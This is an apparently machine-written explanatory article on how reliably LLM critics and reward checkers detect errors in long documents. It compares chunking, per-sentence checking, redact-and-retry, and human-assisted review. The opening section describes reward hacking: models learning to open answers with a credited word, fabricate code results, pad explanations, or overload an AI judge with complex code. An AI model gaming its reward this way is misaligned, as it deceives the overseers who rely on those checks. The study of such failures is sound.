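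### What uneven detection could teach a model

In a common form of training, a model writes several answers to the same question and a reward model scores each one. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the reward model misses an error and gives that answer the same score as one without it, training doesn't teach the model to avoid the error.

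Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a formula for random mistakes by a checker that only accepts or rejects. They shrink the learning signal by a factor of

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

Suppose a checker never rejects a right answer, but misses 10% of errors at the end of an answer and 40% of those in the middle. The formula, applied to each position separately, gives a *J* of 0.9 for late errors and 0.6 for middle ones. The model would still learn to avoid middle errors, but more slowly than it learns to avoid late ones. If the checker missed every middle error, *J* for that position would be zero and training would do nothing to remove those errors.

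Made-up details can make an answer look thorough, so a model might also learn to raise its reward by placing them where the penalty is lowest, or by writing longer answers in which errors are harder to find. This is an inference from how training works. None of the training experiments described here made a checker's misses depend on where the error was.

Models can exploit other consistent mistakes in the checker used to train them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it, and its accuracy levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code with a made-up result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Moderate random mistakes by the checker mostly slowed training.

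A checker that misses one kind of error can have a similar effect. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. One of their checkers couldn't detect irrelevant reasons, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. That checker's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. With an exact checker, the true score rose to 0.87. An AI judge did no harm in the same experiment.

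Other results suggest that a judge's weakness at certain positions might do less damage. Gupta and Joshi note that in the arithmetic experiments, the model didn't exploit a word that earned credit only half the time. A judge that catches some errors in the middle of an answer may be similarly hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that faulty tests accepted some wrong programs and raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but attributes this to selection rather than to anything the model learned.

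On the other hand, models can find unplanned weaknesses in a judge. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a training run in which an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which led an AI judge to approve them wrongly. If training did leave more errors in the middle of long answers, a critic that also misses errors there would be a poor choice for checking those answers.

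## Does reading in smaller pieces restore detection, and at what cost?

When Sovrano and colleagues split vulnerable code files into pieces, models found about 37% more flaws than they did in whole files, but still missed nearly half. Splitting shortens the text a model has to check at once, but it can put the passages that together reveal an inconsistency into different pieces. Other remedies keep the whole text in the input and give the model a narrower task.

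### The same errors in shorter texts

In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) used the same translations at every length to separate length from difficulty. They asked GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 to list the errors in machine translations that human annotators had already marked. The models received the translations as segments of one or a few sentences (103 tokens on average, including the original text), as whole documents (507 tokens), and in random groups of five documents (2,713 tokens).

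The models listed fewer errors when they received more text at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error list for a whole document averaged about 300 tokens, while its lists for the document's separate segments totaled about 1,000. Domhan and Zhu found that 99% of ordinary chatbot replies are shorter than 516 tokens, so models may have learned to stop before a long list is complete. Attention being spread over too much text is a less likely cause, because a 507-token document takes up very little of the context window.

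The extra items in a longer list of errors may be false alarms. Domhan and Zhu also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated examples of all three sizes, and its error counts then varied much less with length. The fine-tuned model listed fewer errors in segments and single documents than the other methods did but still ranked translation systems accurately, so some of the extra items in the other methods' lists may have added little.

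### Chunking with overlap

Software can split a text into overlapping chunks, each starting with the end of the previous one. A critic checks each chunk separately, and the software merges the lists of errors. With 1,000-token chunks and a 200-token overlap, any passage of up to 200 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk, and the critic reads about 25% more text than it would without overlap.

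Splitting the text into short pieces counters the length effect, and the critic starts a new list of errors for each piece. Overlapping the pieces keeps together errors that a cut would otherwise divide. But neither step puts pages 3 and 40 of the ferry report in the same piece.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, split the result of chunking into three factors: what the split itself loses, what the model gets wrong within a piece, and what goes wrong in the merging. A version of their formula for error-finding is

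recall = *v* × *d* × *m*,

where *v* is the share of errors visible within a single piece, *d* is the share of those that the critic finds, and *m* is the share of those that survive the merging. As an invented example, if the three values are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, recall is about 50%. Chunking would then beat a critic that finds 40% of the errors in the whole text, but not one that finds 60%.

Xu and colleagues tested chunking on tasks other than error detection. The table gives scores out of 100 on 128,000-token inputs, first with the whole text and then with the best of seven piece sizes.

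| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the partner of a given string | 15 → 100 | 60 → 100 |
| Find, say, the second-smallest number in a list | 9 → 57 | 11 → 55 |
| Answer questions about a long text | 56 → 63 | 23 → 42 |
| Name a masked character in a script | 18 → 17 | 19 → 18 |

When reading the list in pieces, both models scored higher on the number task than the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 33 with the whole list. Splitting the script didn't help on the character task, because the clues to who is speaking are spread throughout it. Llama's score on that task fell to 4 with pieces of 1,000 tokens. Finding inconsistencies spread across a text is more like the character task than a lookup.

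Adding a 1,000-token overlap between pieces made little difference. Llama's score on the questions fell from 63 to 54 with pieces of 16,000 tokens and from 55 to 53 with pieces of 4,000. Few answers in these tasks may have been split across pieces, so overlap could still help when a faulty sentence falls on a boundary.

The number task also shows why the instructions for each piece need care. The second-smallest number in a list may be the smallest in its piece, so the model has to return the two smallest numbers from every piece. Similarly, a critic that returns only the errors it sees on page 3 of the ferry report will discard the passenger total.

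### False alarms from 50 pieces

Each piece is another chance for a false alarm. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose software splits a report into 50 pieces, only one of which contains an error, and the critic raises a false alarm on 4% of clean pieces. The 49 clean pieces produce

49 × 0.04 = 1.96

false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.96⁴⁹ ≈ 86%.

The second calculation assumes that false alarms in different pieces are independent. If the same odd phrase causes the critic to raise a false alarm wherever it occurs, some reports will have many false alarms and others will have few or none, but the average will still be about two per report.

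Suppose the critic also catches the real error 80% of the time. With a 4% false-alarm rate per piece, its list contains an average of 0.8 real errors and 1.96 false alarms, so its precision is about 29%. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the report below 10%, the rate per piece would have to be about 0.2%.

A second check can discard some false alarms, but it will usually discard some real errors too. If it keeps 90% of the real errors and 20% of the false alarms, precision rises to about 65% and recall falls from 80% to 72%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long a person takes to dismiss a false alarm and how much harm a missed error would do.

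### Checking one sentence with the whole text in view

Many of the false alarms in chunked code came from missing context. Domhan and Zhu's method, focus sentence prompting, avoids this by including the full original and its translation in every prompt, followed by one sentence to check. Each sentence gets a separate prompt.

This made the number of listed errors vary less across the three text sizes, especially for GPT-4o. In the longest inputs, the models' marks also matched the human annotators' more closely, so the extra reports weren't just noise. The models still received the full text, so its length can't have been the main obstacle. They apparently did better because each answer could be short, or because the sentence to check came at the end.

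Retrieval tests suggest that the second reason could matter, since repeating a buried maths problem at the end restored most of the lost accuracy. But the experimenters knew which problem to repeat, whereas someone looking for an unknown error doesn't know which passage contains it. The only general alternative is to repeat every passage in turn, as focus sentence prompting does.

If the critic checks each sentence in a separate prompt that includes the whole report, it has to process the report once per sentence. A report of 35,000 tokens has about 1,400 sentences if they average 25 tokens, so the critic would process about 49 million tokens. Prompt caching reduces the computation by reusing the model's work on the report, which every prompt shares. Checking a paragraph at a time would also reduce the number of prompts.

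The method can't detect a sentence missing from a translation, because there is no sentence to check. Domhan and Zhu didn't test whether it finds inconsistencies across a document. In principle it could, since the model can compare each sentence with the rest of the document, but the model would still have to find the conflicting passage in a long text.

### LOVA: measuring attention line by line

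An earlier method for code checks one line at a time without asking for a verdict on each. In *If LLMs Would Just Look*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started with a program in which they had planted a vulnerability in line 70. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly named lines 18, 82 and 92. When they told it to pay attention to line 70, it identified the flaw. The same instruction didn't make it flag line 70 in the clean version.

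Since nobody knows in advance which line to highlight, their system, LOVA, highlights all of them:

1. It numbers the lines and runs the model once without highlighting any of them.
2. It runs the model again for each line, with an instruction to pay attention to that line number.
3. For each run, it records how much attention the last token of the prompt gives to every line, in every layer of the model.
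4. It subtracts the attention values of the first run from those of each highlighted run, keeping the values for the highlighted line and for the instructions.
5. A small neural network, trained on code with known vulnerabilities, turns these differences into a score for each line.

The method addresses the risk that a vulnerable line gets too little attention in long code. The table compares it with directly asking the same model for the vulnerable lines, using two sets of C and C++ code: single functions that average 60 lines and whole files that average 230. All figures are percentages.

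| Code | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Simple request | 7.8 | 43.4 | 13.1 |
| Functions | LOVA | 37.6 | 13.2 | 19.5 |
| Files | Simple request | 2.4 | 45.1 | 4.6 |
| Files | LOVA | 29.9 | 10.5 | 15.5 |

LOVA raised F1 by cutting false alarms, but recall fell by more than two thirds. LOVA is therefore a poor choice for someone mainly worried about missed errors, at least at the threshold Li and colleagues used. But it was much better at ranking lines. Its top-ranked line was vulnerable in 35.8% of the files, compared with 5.1% for the simple request. A developer who already knows a file is vulnerable could start from that ranking.

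The comparison favours LOVA because its neural network learned from labelled examples in the same dataset, while the model answering the simple request had no such training. Every program in the test contained a vulnerability, so the test didn't measure how often LOVA flags lines in clean programs. The programs were also shorter than 4,000 tokens. LOVA takes 231 runs for a 230-line file and needs the model's internal attention values, which companies don't normally provide for closed models.

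### Removing what the critic has found

A critic that stops after its first finding can miss a second error even in a short text. The redact-and-retry method in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* deals with this by deleting what the critic has already reported:

1. The model says whether the document contradicts itself and quotes the contradictory sentences.
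2. The software deletes those sentences and asks the same question about what remains.
3. This repeats until the model answers that there is no contradiction.
4. In a final filter step, the model receives only the quoted sentences and picks out those that are really inconsistent. It must keep at least one.

The researchers tried this on ContraDoc, whose documents average about 38 sentences. They also joined pairs of altered documents to make longer ones with two planted errors each. For comparison, they asked the original question several times about the whole document, took a majority vote on whether it had a contradiction, and pooled the sentences quoted in the answers.

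| GPT-4o | One pass | Repeated passes | Delete and retry | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted error: quoted it | 53.6% | 55.6% | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| Two planted errors: quoted both | 0% | 4.6% | 35.1% | 5.4% |
| Sentences quoted, two-error documents | 2.0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| Clean documents flagged | 39.9% | 29.7% | 39.9% | 39.9% |

GPT-4o never quoted both planted errors in one pass. It quoted about two sentences per document whether there were one or two errors, just enough to show one contradiction. Repeating the question hardly helped, probably because the model kept returning to the same contradiction. Deleting the quoted sentences forced it to look elsewhere.

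The filter then undid most of the gain on two-error documents. It discarded 34% of the planted sentences the retries had found, and again left an average of only 2.5 sentences. It may have removed real errors because it didn't have the document, and an error can look harmless when the sentence it contradicts isn't on the list. A filter that received the surrounding text might do better, but the researchers didn't test one.

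Redact-and-retry also can't help when the model first judges a document consistent, because the retries never begin. This happened with 24% of the one-error documents. The method doesn't reduce the number of clean documents flagged either, because the first answer determines whether a document is flagged. With the weaker Llama 3.2 90B, the share of single errors quoted rose from 41.2% to 47.5% after the retries, then fell to 40.8% after the filter.

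### Repeated passes in different orders

The repeated passes in this experiment all used the same sentence order, so an error in a bad position stayed there. Changing the order between passes could counter the position effect. In the invented grid for the unclosed bracket, the model found the error in 45% of trials in the middle of the longest text and 80% at the top. If a second pass moved the middle section to the top, the chance of finding the error at least once would be

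1 − (0.55 × 0.20) = 89%,

provided that a miss in one pass made a miss in the other no more likely. Real passes are unlikely to be that independent, because an error the model doesn't understand will escape it in any order.

Keeping everything flagged in any pass raises recall but accumulates false alarms. A majority vote across passes tends to remove false alarms, along with real errors found in only one pass. In the ContraDoc test, voting lowered the share of clean documents flagged by about 10 percentage points.

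Reordering suits texts whose parts stand alone, such as a list of functions or a set of separate contracts. In an argument, a story or an agent log, it can create contradictions, because a result may appear before the step that produced it. The fault localisation tests showed that order can change the results a great deal, but they did not show that combining several orders finds more bugs.

### Errors that span several pieces

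To catch an inconsistency between two pieces, the software could give the critic every possible pair of pieces. With 50 pieces, there are

50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225

pairs. Each piece appears in 49 of them, so the critic reads the equivalent of the whole report 49 times. For a report of 35,000 tokens, that is about 1.7 million tokens. If the false-alarm rate is 4% per pair and only one pair contains the inconsistency, the other 1,224 pairs produce about 49 false alarms.

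Larger pieces require less reading. Ten pieces make 45 pairs, and the critic reads the text nine times over, but each pair is 7,000 tokens long instead of 1,400, so some of the length effect returns. Checking pairs can also miss an inconsistency when the evidence for it is spread over more than two pieces.

It takes less computation to extract the statements that might conflict and compare only those. The model could go through the ferry report once and record every passenger figure with its period and page number. An ordinary program could then add up the quarterly figures and report the mismatch. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues note that many tasks about pairs can be solved with this kind of shortcut, where the model looks at each entry only once. They had to design their own pairs task to rule it out.

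Extraction works well for figures, dates and defined terms, because the software can group them by subject. It works less well for conceptual conflicts, where the conflicting passages may share no label. It also depends on the model recording the right details before anyone knows which ones will matter.

### Summarising distant parts

Summaries have the same problem. Summarizing page 3 as "passenger numbers held steady" omits the 48,200, so later comparisons can't use it. For this reason, the segment-and-retrieve method tested on LongRCA Bench returned to the original text of suspicious steps before its final decision.

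*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) keeps different amounts of detail for different parts of an agent log. When the model checks a step, it receives that step and the task instructions in full, a short summary of the two steps before, and a rough outline of everything earlier. To report an error, it must quote both the mistaken words and the words they conflict with. Later stages set aside errors that the agent repaired or that did no harm, then choose the one that caused the failure.

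On seven sets of failed runs, this raised the average share of exactly correct answers from 25.7% to 34.1%, compared with giving the same model the log in one prompt. On the longest set, 86 software-engineering logs averaging about 120 steps, correct answers rose from 15 to 21, an increase that could be due to chance.

The summaries seem to matter more than the step-by-step checking. On two of the sets, the full method averaged 38.6% and a single prompt averaged 30.1%. When Qi and colleagues kept the step-by-step procedure but replaced the summaries with a log truncated to fit, the average fell to 17.6%. Checking a step carefully apparently helps little if the instruction or result that the step conflicts with is missing.

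Mistakes also carry over from one stage to the next. If the model misses an error in the first stage, that error will usually be absent from the final comparison, although the model can add a candidate in the last stage if it finds strong evidence. In the longest logs, the method was right only just over 20% of the time.

### Agents that search and reread

An agent can choose which parts of a text to reread. The recursive method of Zhang and colleagues puts the text in a programming environment instead of in the prompt. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text, split it and call itself on the pieces, then combines the answers.

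Reading in smaller pieces should help most when a task depends on nearly every line, because models handle such tasks much better in short texts. On *Oolong* (2025), a test of this kind, GPT-5's score fell from 85.6 with inputs of 8,000 tokens to 46.4 with 128,000, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 90.9 to 62.4. The recursive method improved results on this test considerably. On a simple needle test, the models were already close to 100% without it.

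Rereading also has drawbacks. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the main experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, describes models making redundant calls to themselves, with long delays, very high token use and answers that no longer followed the required format. The models were not asked to find errors in any of these tests, so the gains may not carry over to proofreading.

Searching is also harder when the target is unknown. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B either a full text of 128,000 tokens or only the passages a search system retrieved. On a string lookup task, where the question supplies an exact search term, retrieval raised the score from 15 to about 80. On questions about a long text, it lowered the score from 56 to 38 or 14, depending on the search system.

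An agent looking for errors can partly get around this by writing its own searches. After reading that the ferry carried 48,200 passengers, it could search the report for every other mention of passengers. Each search is a lookup, which models do well. But the agent has to decide that the figure is worth checking, and a keyword search may miss a mention if the report says "passengers" on one page and "foot traffic" on another. An agent may also skip pages, so a user who wants full coverage should have the software record which pages the agent opened.

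### Which remedy suits which error

The table matches kinds of error with the remedies most likely to help. Where no experiment has tested a remedy on that kind of error, the match is based on how the remedy works.

| Error | Remedy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Local error, such as an unclosed bracket | Chunking with a short overlap | False alarms grow with the number of pieces |
| Error in one sentence that depends on context elsewhere | Checking each sentence with the whole text in view | The critic processes the text many times |
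| Several separate contradictions in a short text | Deleting reported sentences and asking again | Fails if the first answer is "none" |
| Error in a bad position, in a text whose parts stand alone | Repeated passes in different orders | Little direct evidence, and more false alarms unless the passes vote |
| Conflicting figures, dates or terms | Extracting them all, then comparing | A detail missed in extraction is lost |
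| First mistake in a long agent log | Summaries of distant steps, with the original text of suspicious ones | Accuracy is still low |
| Conceptual conflict, or something missing from the text | Reading the whole text, with searches to follow up each promise or claim | The critic has to suspect something first |

A sensible approach would be to check the ferry report in chunks for local errors first, then extract the figures and have a program check the sums. Each step requires reading the text about once, so together they take far less computation than checking 1,225 pairs. They would probably catch the bracket and the passenger total, but not a promised section on safety that the company forgot to include.

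## How much does a critic's silence tell you about a long text?

Suppose a critic checks the ferry report in pieces, compares the extracted figures and returns an empty list. The company still has to decide whether to publish. The empty list should reassure it more the less likely an error was to begin with, and the more often this critic catches errors in texts like this one.

### Critics as help for human judges

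Developers often train models on people's judgments of the models' answers. That stops working when an answer is too long or difficult for a person to judge alone. A critic can help by pointing to a specific flaw, since people can often confirm a flaw they wouldn't have found themselves.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Paid reviewers looked for flaws in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. In some summaries, another person had deliberately hidden a flaw. Reviewers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques, so they missed it more than half the time even with help.

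The model had trained only on passages of up to 2,048 tokens. The passages in this experiment had 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, and the researchers noticed no decline in the quality of its critiques. But they mention this only in passing, the passages were less than twice the training limit, and the critic only had to find flaws in summaries of at most one paragraph.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than other contractors did, although those contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. The answers in its training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens, and 95% had no more than 660. McAleese and colleagues call their test snippets "typically quite short" and say they didn't investigate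 bugs spread across many lines. So the two founding studies show that critics help with short answers, but leave open whether they help with long ones.

### What an empty list leaves

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reports (20%) contain a flaw. The critic raises a false alarm on 10% of the 800 clean reports, so it returns an empty list for the other 720. If its recall is 90%, it also returns an empty list for 20 of the flawed reports, so 20 of the 740 empty lists, or 2.7%, belong to flawed reports. If its recall is 50%, 100 of 820 empty lists do, or 12.2%.

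In general, if *p* is the prior chance of a flaw, *r* the recall and *f* the share of clean texts with a false alarm, the chance of a flaw after an empty list is

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

With the same prior and false-alarm rate, if a critic with 30% recall is silent, there is still a 16.3% chance that the text contains an error. With 10% recall, the chance stays at the prior of 20%, because the critic is silent as often about flawed texts as about clean ones.

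Longer texts are also more likely to contain a flaw. If each page has a 0.5% chance of containing one, a 45-page report has a 20% chance of at least one flaw and a 90-page report has a 36% chance. If the critic's recall also fell from 90% on the shorter report to 50% on the longer one, an empty list would leave a 22% chance of a flaw in the longer report, compared with 2.5% in the shorter one. Even before learning anything about the critic, a careful reader should be less reassured by an empty list for a long report than for a short one.

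### When the list isn't empty

Critics rarely return an empty list of errors for a long document. In tests by Lovering and colleagues, GPT-5 reported an average of 3.2 inconsistencies per document. So a critic's silence usually means that its list doesn't mention a particular passage or type of error.

If a critic finds a share *r* of the errors in a text and *k* of its reports are correct, it has probably missed about *k*(1 − *r*)/*r* others. For a given *r*, the more real errors it reports, the more it has probably missed. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker reported 316 mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. The checker also found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. If it found the same share of the real ones, it missed about 175 more, or roughly three per paper. The real number could be higher, since mistakes that authors and reviewers overlooked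 may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Critics on whole papers

Recent tests use longer texts, mostly scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, none longer than 20 pages. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant, and the critics also reviewed a clean copy of each paper. The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%.

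Recall varied widely with the type of error. The table shows recall on the astrophysics papers for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions and for Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which combines several models and looks up the cited papers. The last two columns show what the formula above gives for these figures, using the invented 20% prior and 10% false-alarm rate for each type of error.

| Type of error | GPT-5.5 recall | Skepthical recall | Chance left, GPT-5.5 | Chance left, Skepthical |
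|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported citation | 18% | 47% | 19% | 13% |
| Numerical error | 80% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Mathematical error | 76% | 74% | 6% | 7% |
| General issue | 73% | 82% | 7% | 5% |

If GPT-5.5 reports no problem with the citations, the chance of a citation error barely changes. A model can't reliably tell whether a paper misreports a source the model hasn't read. In the machine-learning papers, though, GPT-5.5 found nearly 60% of the citation errors, probably because it was more familiar with that literature.

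Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 systems caught 71 and the worst 30. All 11 systems missed the same seven errors, which were all omissions. In one paper, for example, he had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, which readers need to judge whether the authors picked only the favourable results.

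Critics did worse on code changes. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) found that eight models raised only 15% to 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised. All eight did better with a structured 2,000-token prompt than with a 2,500-token prompt containing more context. Kumar links the loss to diluted attention, but 500 extra tokens is very little for these models, so the kind of material added may matter more than its length.

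None of these studies was designed to measure how recall changes with text length or error position. Their overall recall figures are averages over both.

### Why average recall misleads

Suppose a critic finds 80% of the errors in the first third of a text, 40% in the middle third and 70% in the last third. These numbers are invented too. If errors are equally common in all three parts, the critic misses an average of

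(20% + 60% + 30%) / 3 ≈ 37%.

If the errors are all in the middle, the critic misses 60% of them. With the same 20% prior chance of a flaw and 10% false-alarm rate, the chance of a flaw when the critic lists no errors is 9% in the first case and 14% in this one.

Errors can easily cluster this way. In a company's annual report, lawyers may have reread the opening pages many times, while the hardest calculations may be in the middle. A critic's average score on a benchmark with evenly spread errors would then overstate how well the critic detects errors in that report.

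Knowing recall by position also helps a person decide what to reread. If errors are spread evenly, 60 of every 110 errors the critic misses in this example are in the middle third. For someone with time to reread only one third of the text, the middle is the best choice, because they could catch about 55% of the missed errors there.

### Errors that a critic notices but doesn't report

The instructions can also lead a model to return an empty list. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a prompt that limited the model to five criticisms per paper, with instructions to raise only significant issues and avoid speculation when uncertain. Those rules are sensible for a review, but the model might say nothing about a page only because five other problems seemed worse.

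The wording of the request can change recall a great deal, so a recall figure applies only to the prompt that produced it. On the astrophysics papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the planted errors when Zubeldia and colleagues gave it a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 37% when they gave it 978 lines of instructions. GPT-5.5 found about 61% with either prompt.

A model can find an error and still leave it out of its final answer. *ProReviewer* (2026) introduces a reviewer that keeps a log while it investigates a paper. Its reviews mentioned the planted error in 27% of 115 papers, the best result among the systems compared. In some of the failures, the reviewer had identified the error in its log but left it out of the review, so a user with access to the log could still find it.

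Training can have a similar effect. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the bugs contractors had planted. One version also produced fewer false reports than ordinary ChatGPT but less complete lists on naturally occurring bugs.

A model may also have information about a flaw that it leaves out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues had a model choose between two summaries, either by judging directly which was less likely to have flaws or by writing critiques that people then rated for severity. The direct judgments picked better summaries, and larger models didn't close the gap. On addition problems and reading questions, though, the critiques did better. It could therefore be useful to ask a critic for both a list of errors and the probability that the text contains one, though neither answer replaces the other. When McAleese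 and colleagues trained a separate model to judge whether code contained a planted bug, critics still caught about 54% of the bugs in the cases where that model was most confidently wrong.

### Several silent critics

One way to find errors that a critic misses is to ask other critics. In Litvak's test, pooling all the systems' reports raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93 out of 100. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

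But silence from two critics is weaker evidence that a text is free of errors than their separate recall figures suggest. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed only about one error in 6,500. They all missed 7 in 100, because some errors are hard for every system. Multiplying the miss rates of several critics can therefore greatly underestimate the chance that they all missed an error.

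Pooling also makes the list of comments longer. GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning made 704 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 70 per paper. Nobody checked how many were right.

### Are human readers more reliable?

People miss errors too, and their approval can also be weak evidence. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge 15 ChatGPT answers to critical-thinking questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had planted a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning. The table gives the study's estimates of how often people judged the answers correctly.

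| | Short answers | Medium answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Accepted a right answer | 72% | 81% | 80% |

If an answer has a 20% prior chance of containing an error, a person's approval would lower that chance to about 18% for a long answer and about 12% for a medium one.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot", but the evidence is weak. The seven wrong answers were split into three length groups, with an average of only two or three per group, and the groups contained answers to different questions. One easy question in the medium group could produce the peak. The uncertainty ranges for medium answers (36% to 71%) and long answers (17% to 49%) also overlap.

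The longest answer had only 150 words, so the study can't show how people would do on a 45-page report. It does suggest that even a few paragraphs of fluent reasoning can lead people to accept a wrong conclusion. A fair standard for a critic is therefore the errors a real reader would catch in the time available, and readers often miss many.

### The case for critics with low recall

A critic can be useful even if its silence means little. Lovering and colleagues point out that inconsistencies are often "hard to find but easy to verify". Once a critic has pointed to the total in the ferry report, anyone can add up the four quarterly figures and confirm the error in a minute, whether the critic finds 20% of errors or 90%.

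Critics also find errors that people have missed, such as the 136 real inconsistencies that GPT-5 found in published research papers. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Most of those answers weren't code, although CriticGPT had been trained on code.

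Verification isn't always easy, however. On difficult programming-competition problems, critics didn't significantly help contractors tell a correct solution from a faulty one. False reports also take time away from reading the text. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer false reports than CriticGPT alone, so a person who filters the list can reduce the time lost.

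Reported errors are easy to verify, which is a good reason to run a critic, but this doesn't make unreported errors any rarer. A company could reasonably run a critic with 30% recall on every document without reducing human checking when the critic reports no errors.

### A test for a critic

Anyone who wants to rely on an empty list needs the critic's recall on similar texts, by length and position. The following test would measure it:

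1. Collect 100 texts of the kind the critic will check. Make versions of about 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens by adding or removing sections from the same source. Choose texts whose sections can move without creating new contradictions.
2. Plant one local error per text, and keep it the same at every length. Place it at five depths, from the top to the bottom, by moving the section around it.
3. In separate copies, plant one distributed inconsistency per text. Vary the gap between the conflicting passages instead of their depth, and keep the midpoint between them at the centre of the text.
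4. Run the critic on the clean version of every text at every length. Experts should check what it reports, because real documents contain errors of their own. If the critic flags the same passage with and without the planted error, don't count it as a detection.
5. Use the same prompt throughout. Limit the length of each quoted passage, as Xi and colleagues did, so that a critic can't score by quoting most of the document. Set any limit on the number of reports high enough that the critic seldom reaches it, and record how many it makes.
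6. Report recall for each combination of length and depth or gap, with local and distributed errors in separate tables. Give the share of clean texts that received a false alarm at each length.

Testing more errors in each combination of conditions makes the recall estimate more precise. If recall is near 50%, the uncertainty is about 20 percentage points either way with 25 errors, 10 points with 100, and 5 points with 400. Zubeldia and colleagues had 15 errors for most combinations of subject, error type and severity, which gives an uncertainty of about 25 points. Testing 100 different errors once each is better than testing ten errors ten times, because repeated runs can't show whether those ten were unusually easy.

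This design needs 1,500 runs for local errors, 1,500 for distributed errors and 300 for clean texts, which total about 115 million input tokens. Litvak paid about 30 cents per paper to run GPT-5.5. At that price, 3,300 runs would cost roughly $1,000, though the longest texts here would cost more. Planting the errors would probably cost more than the runs. Each error took two hours in FIND, so 200 errors would take 400 hours of expert time.
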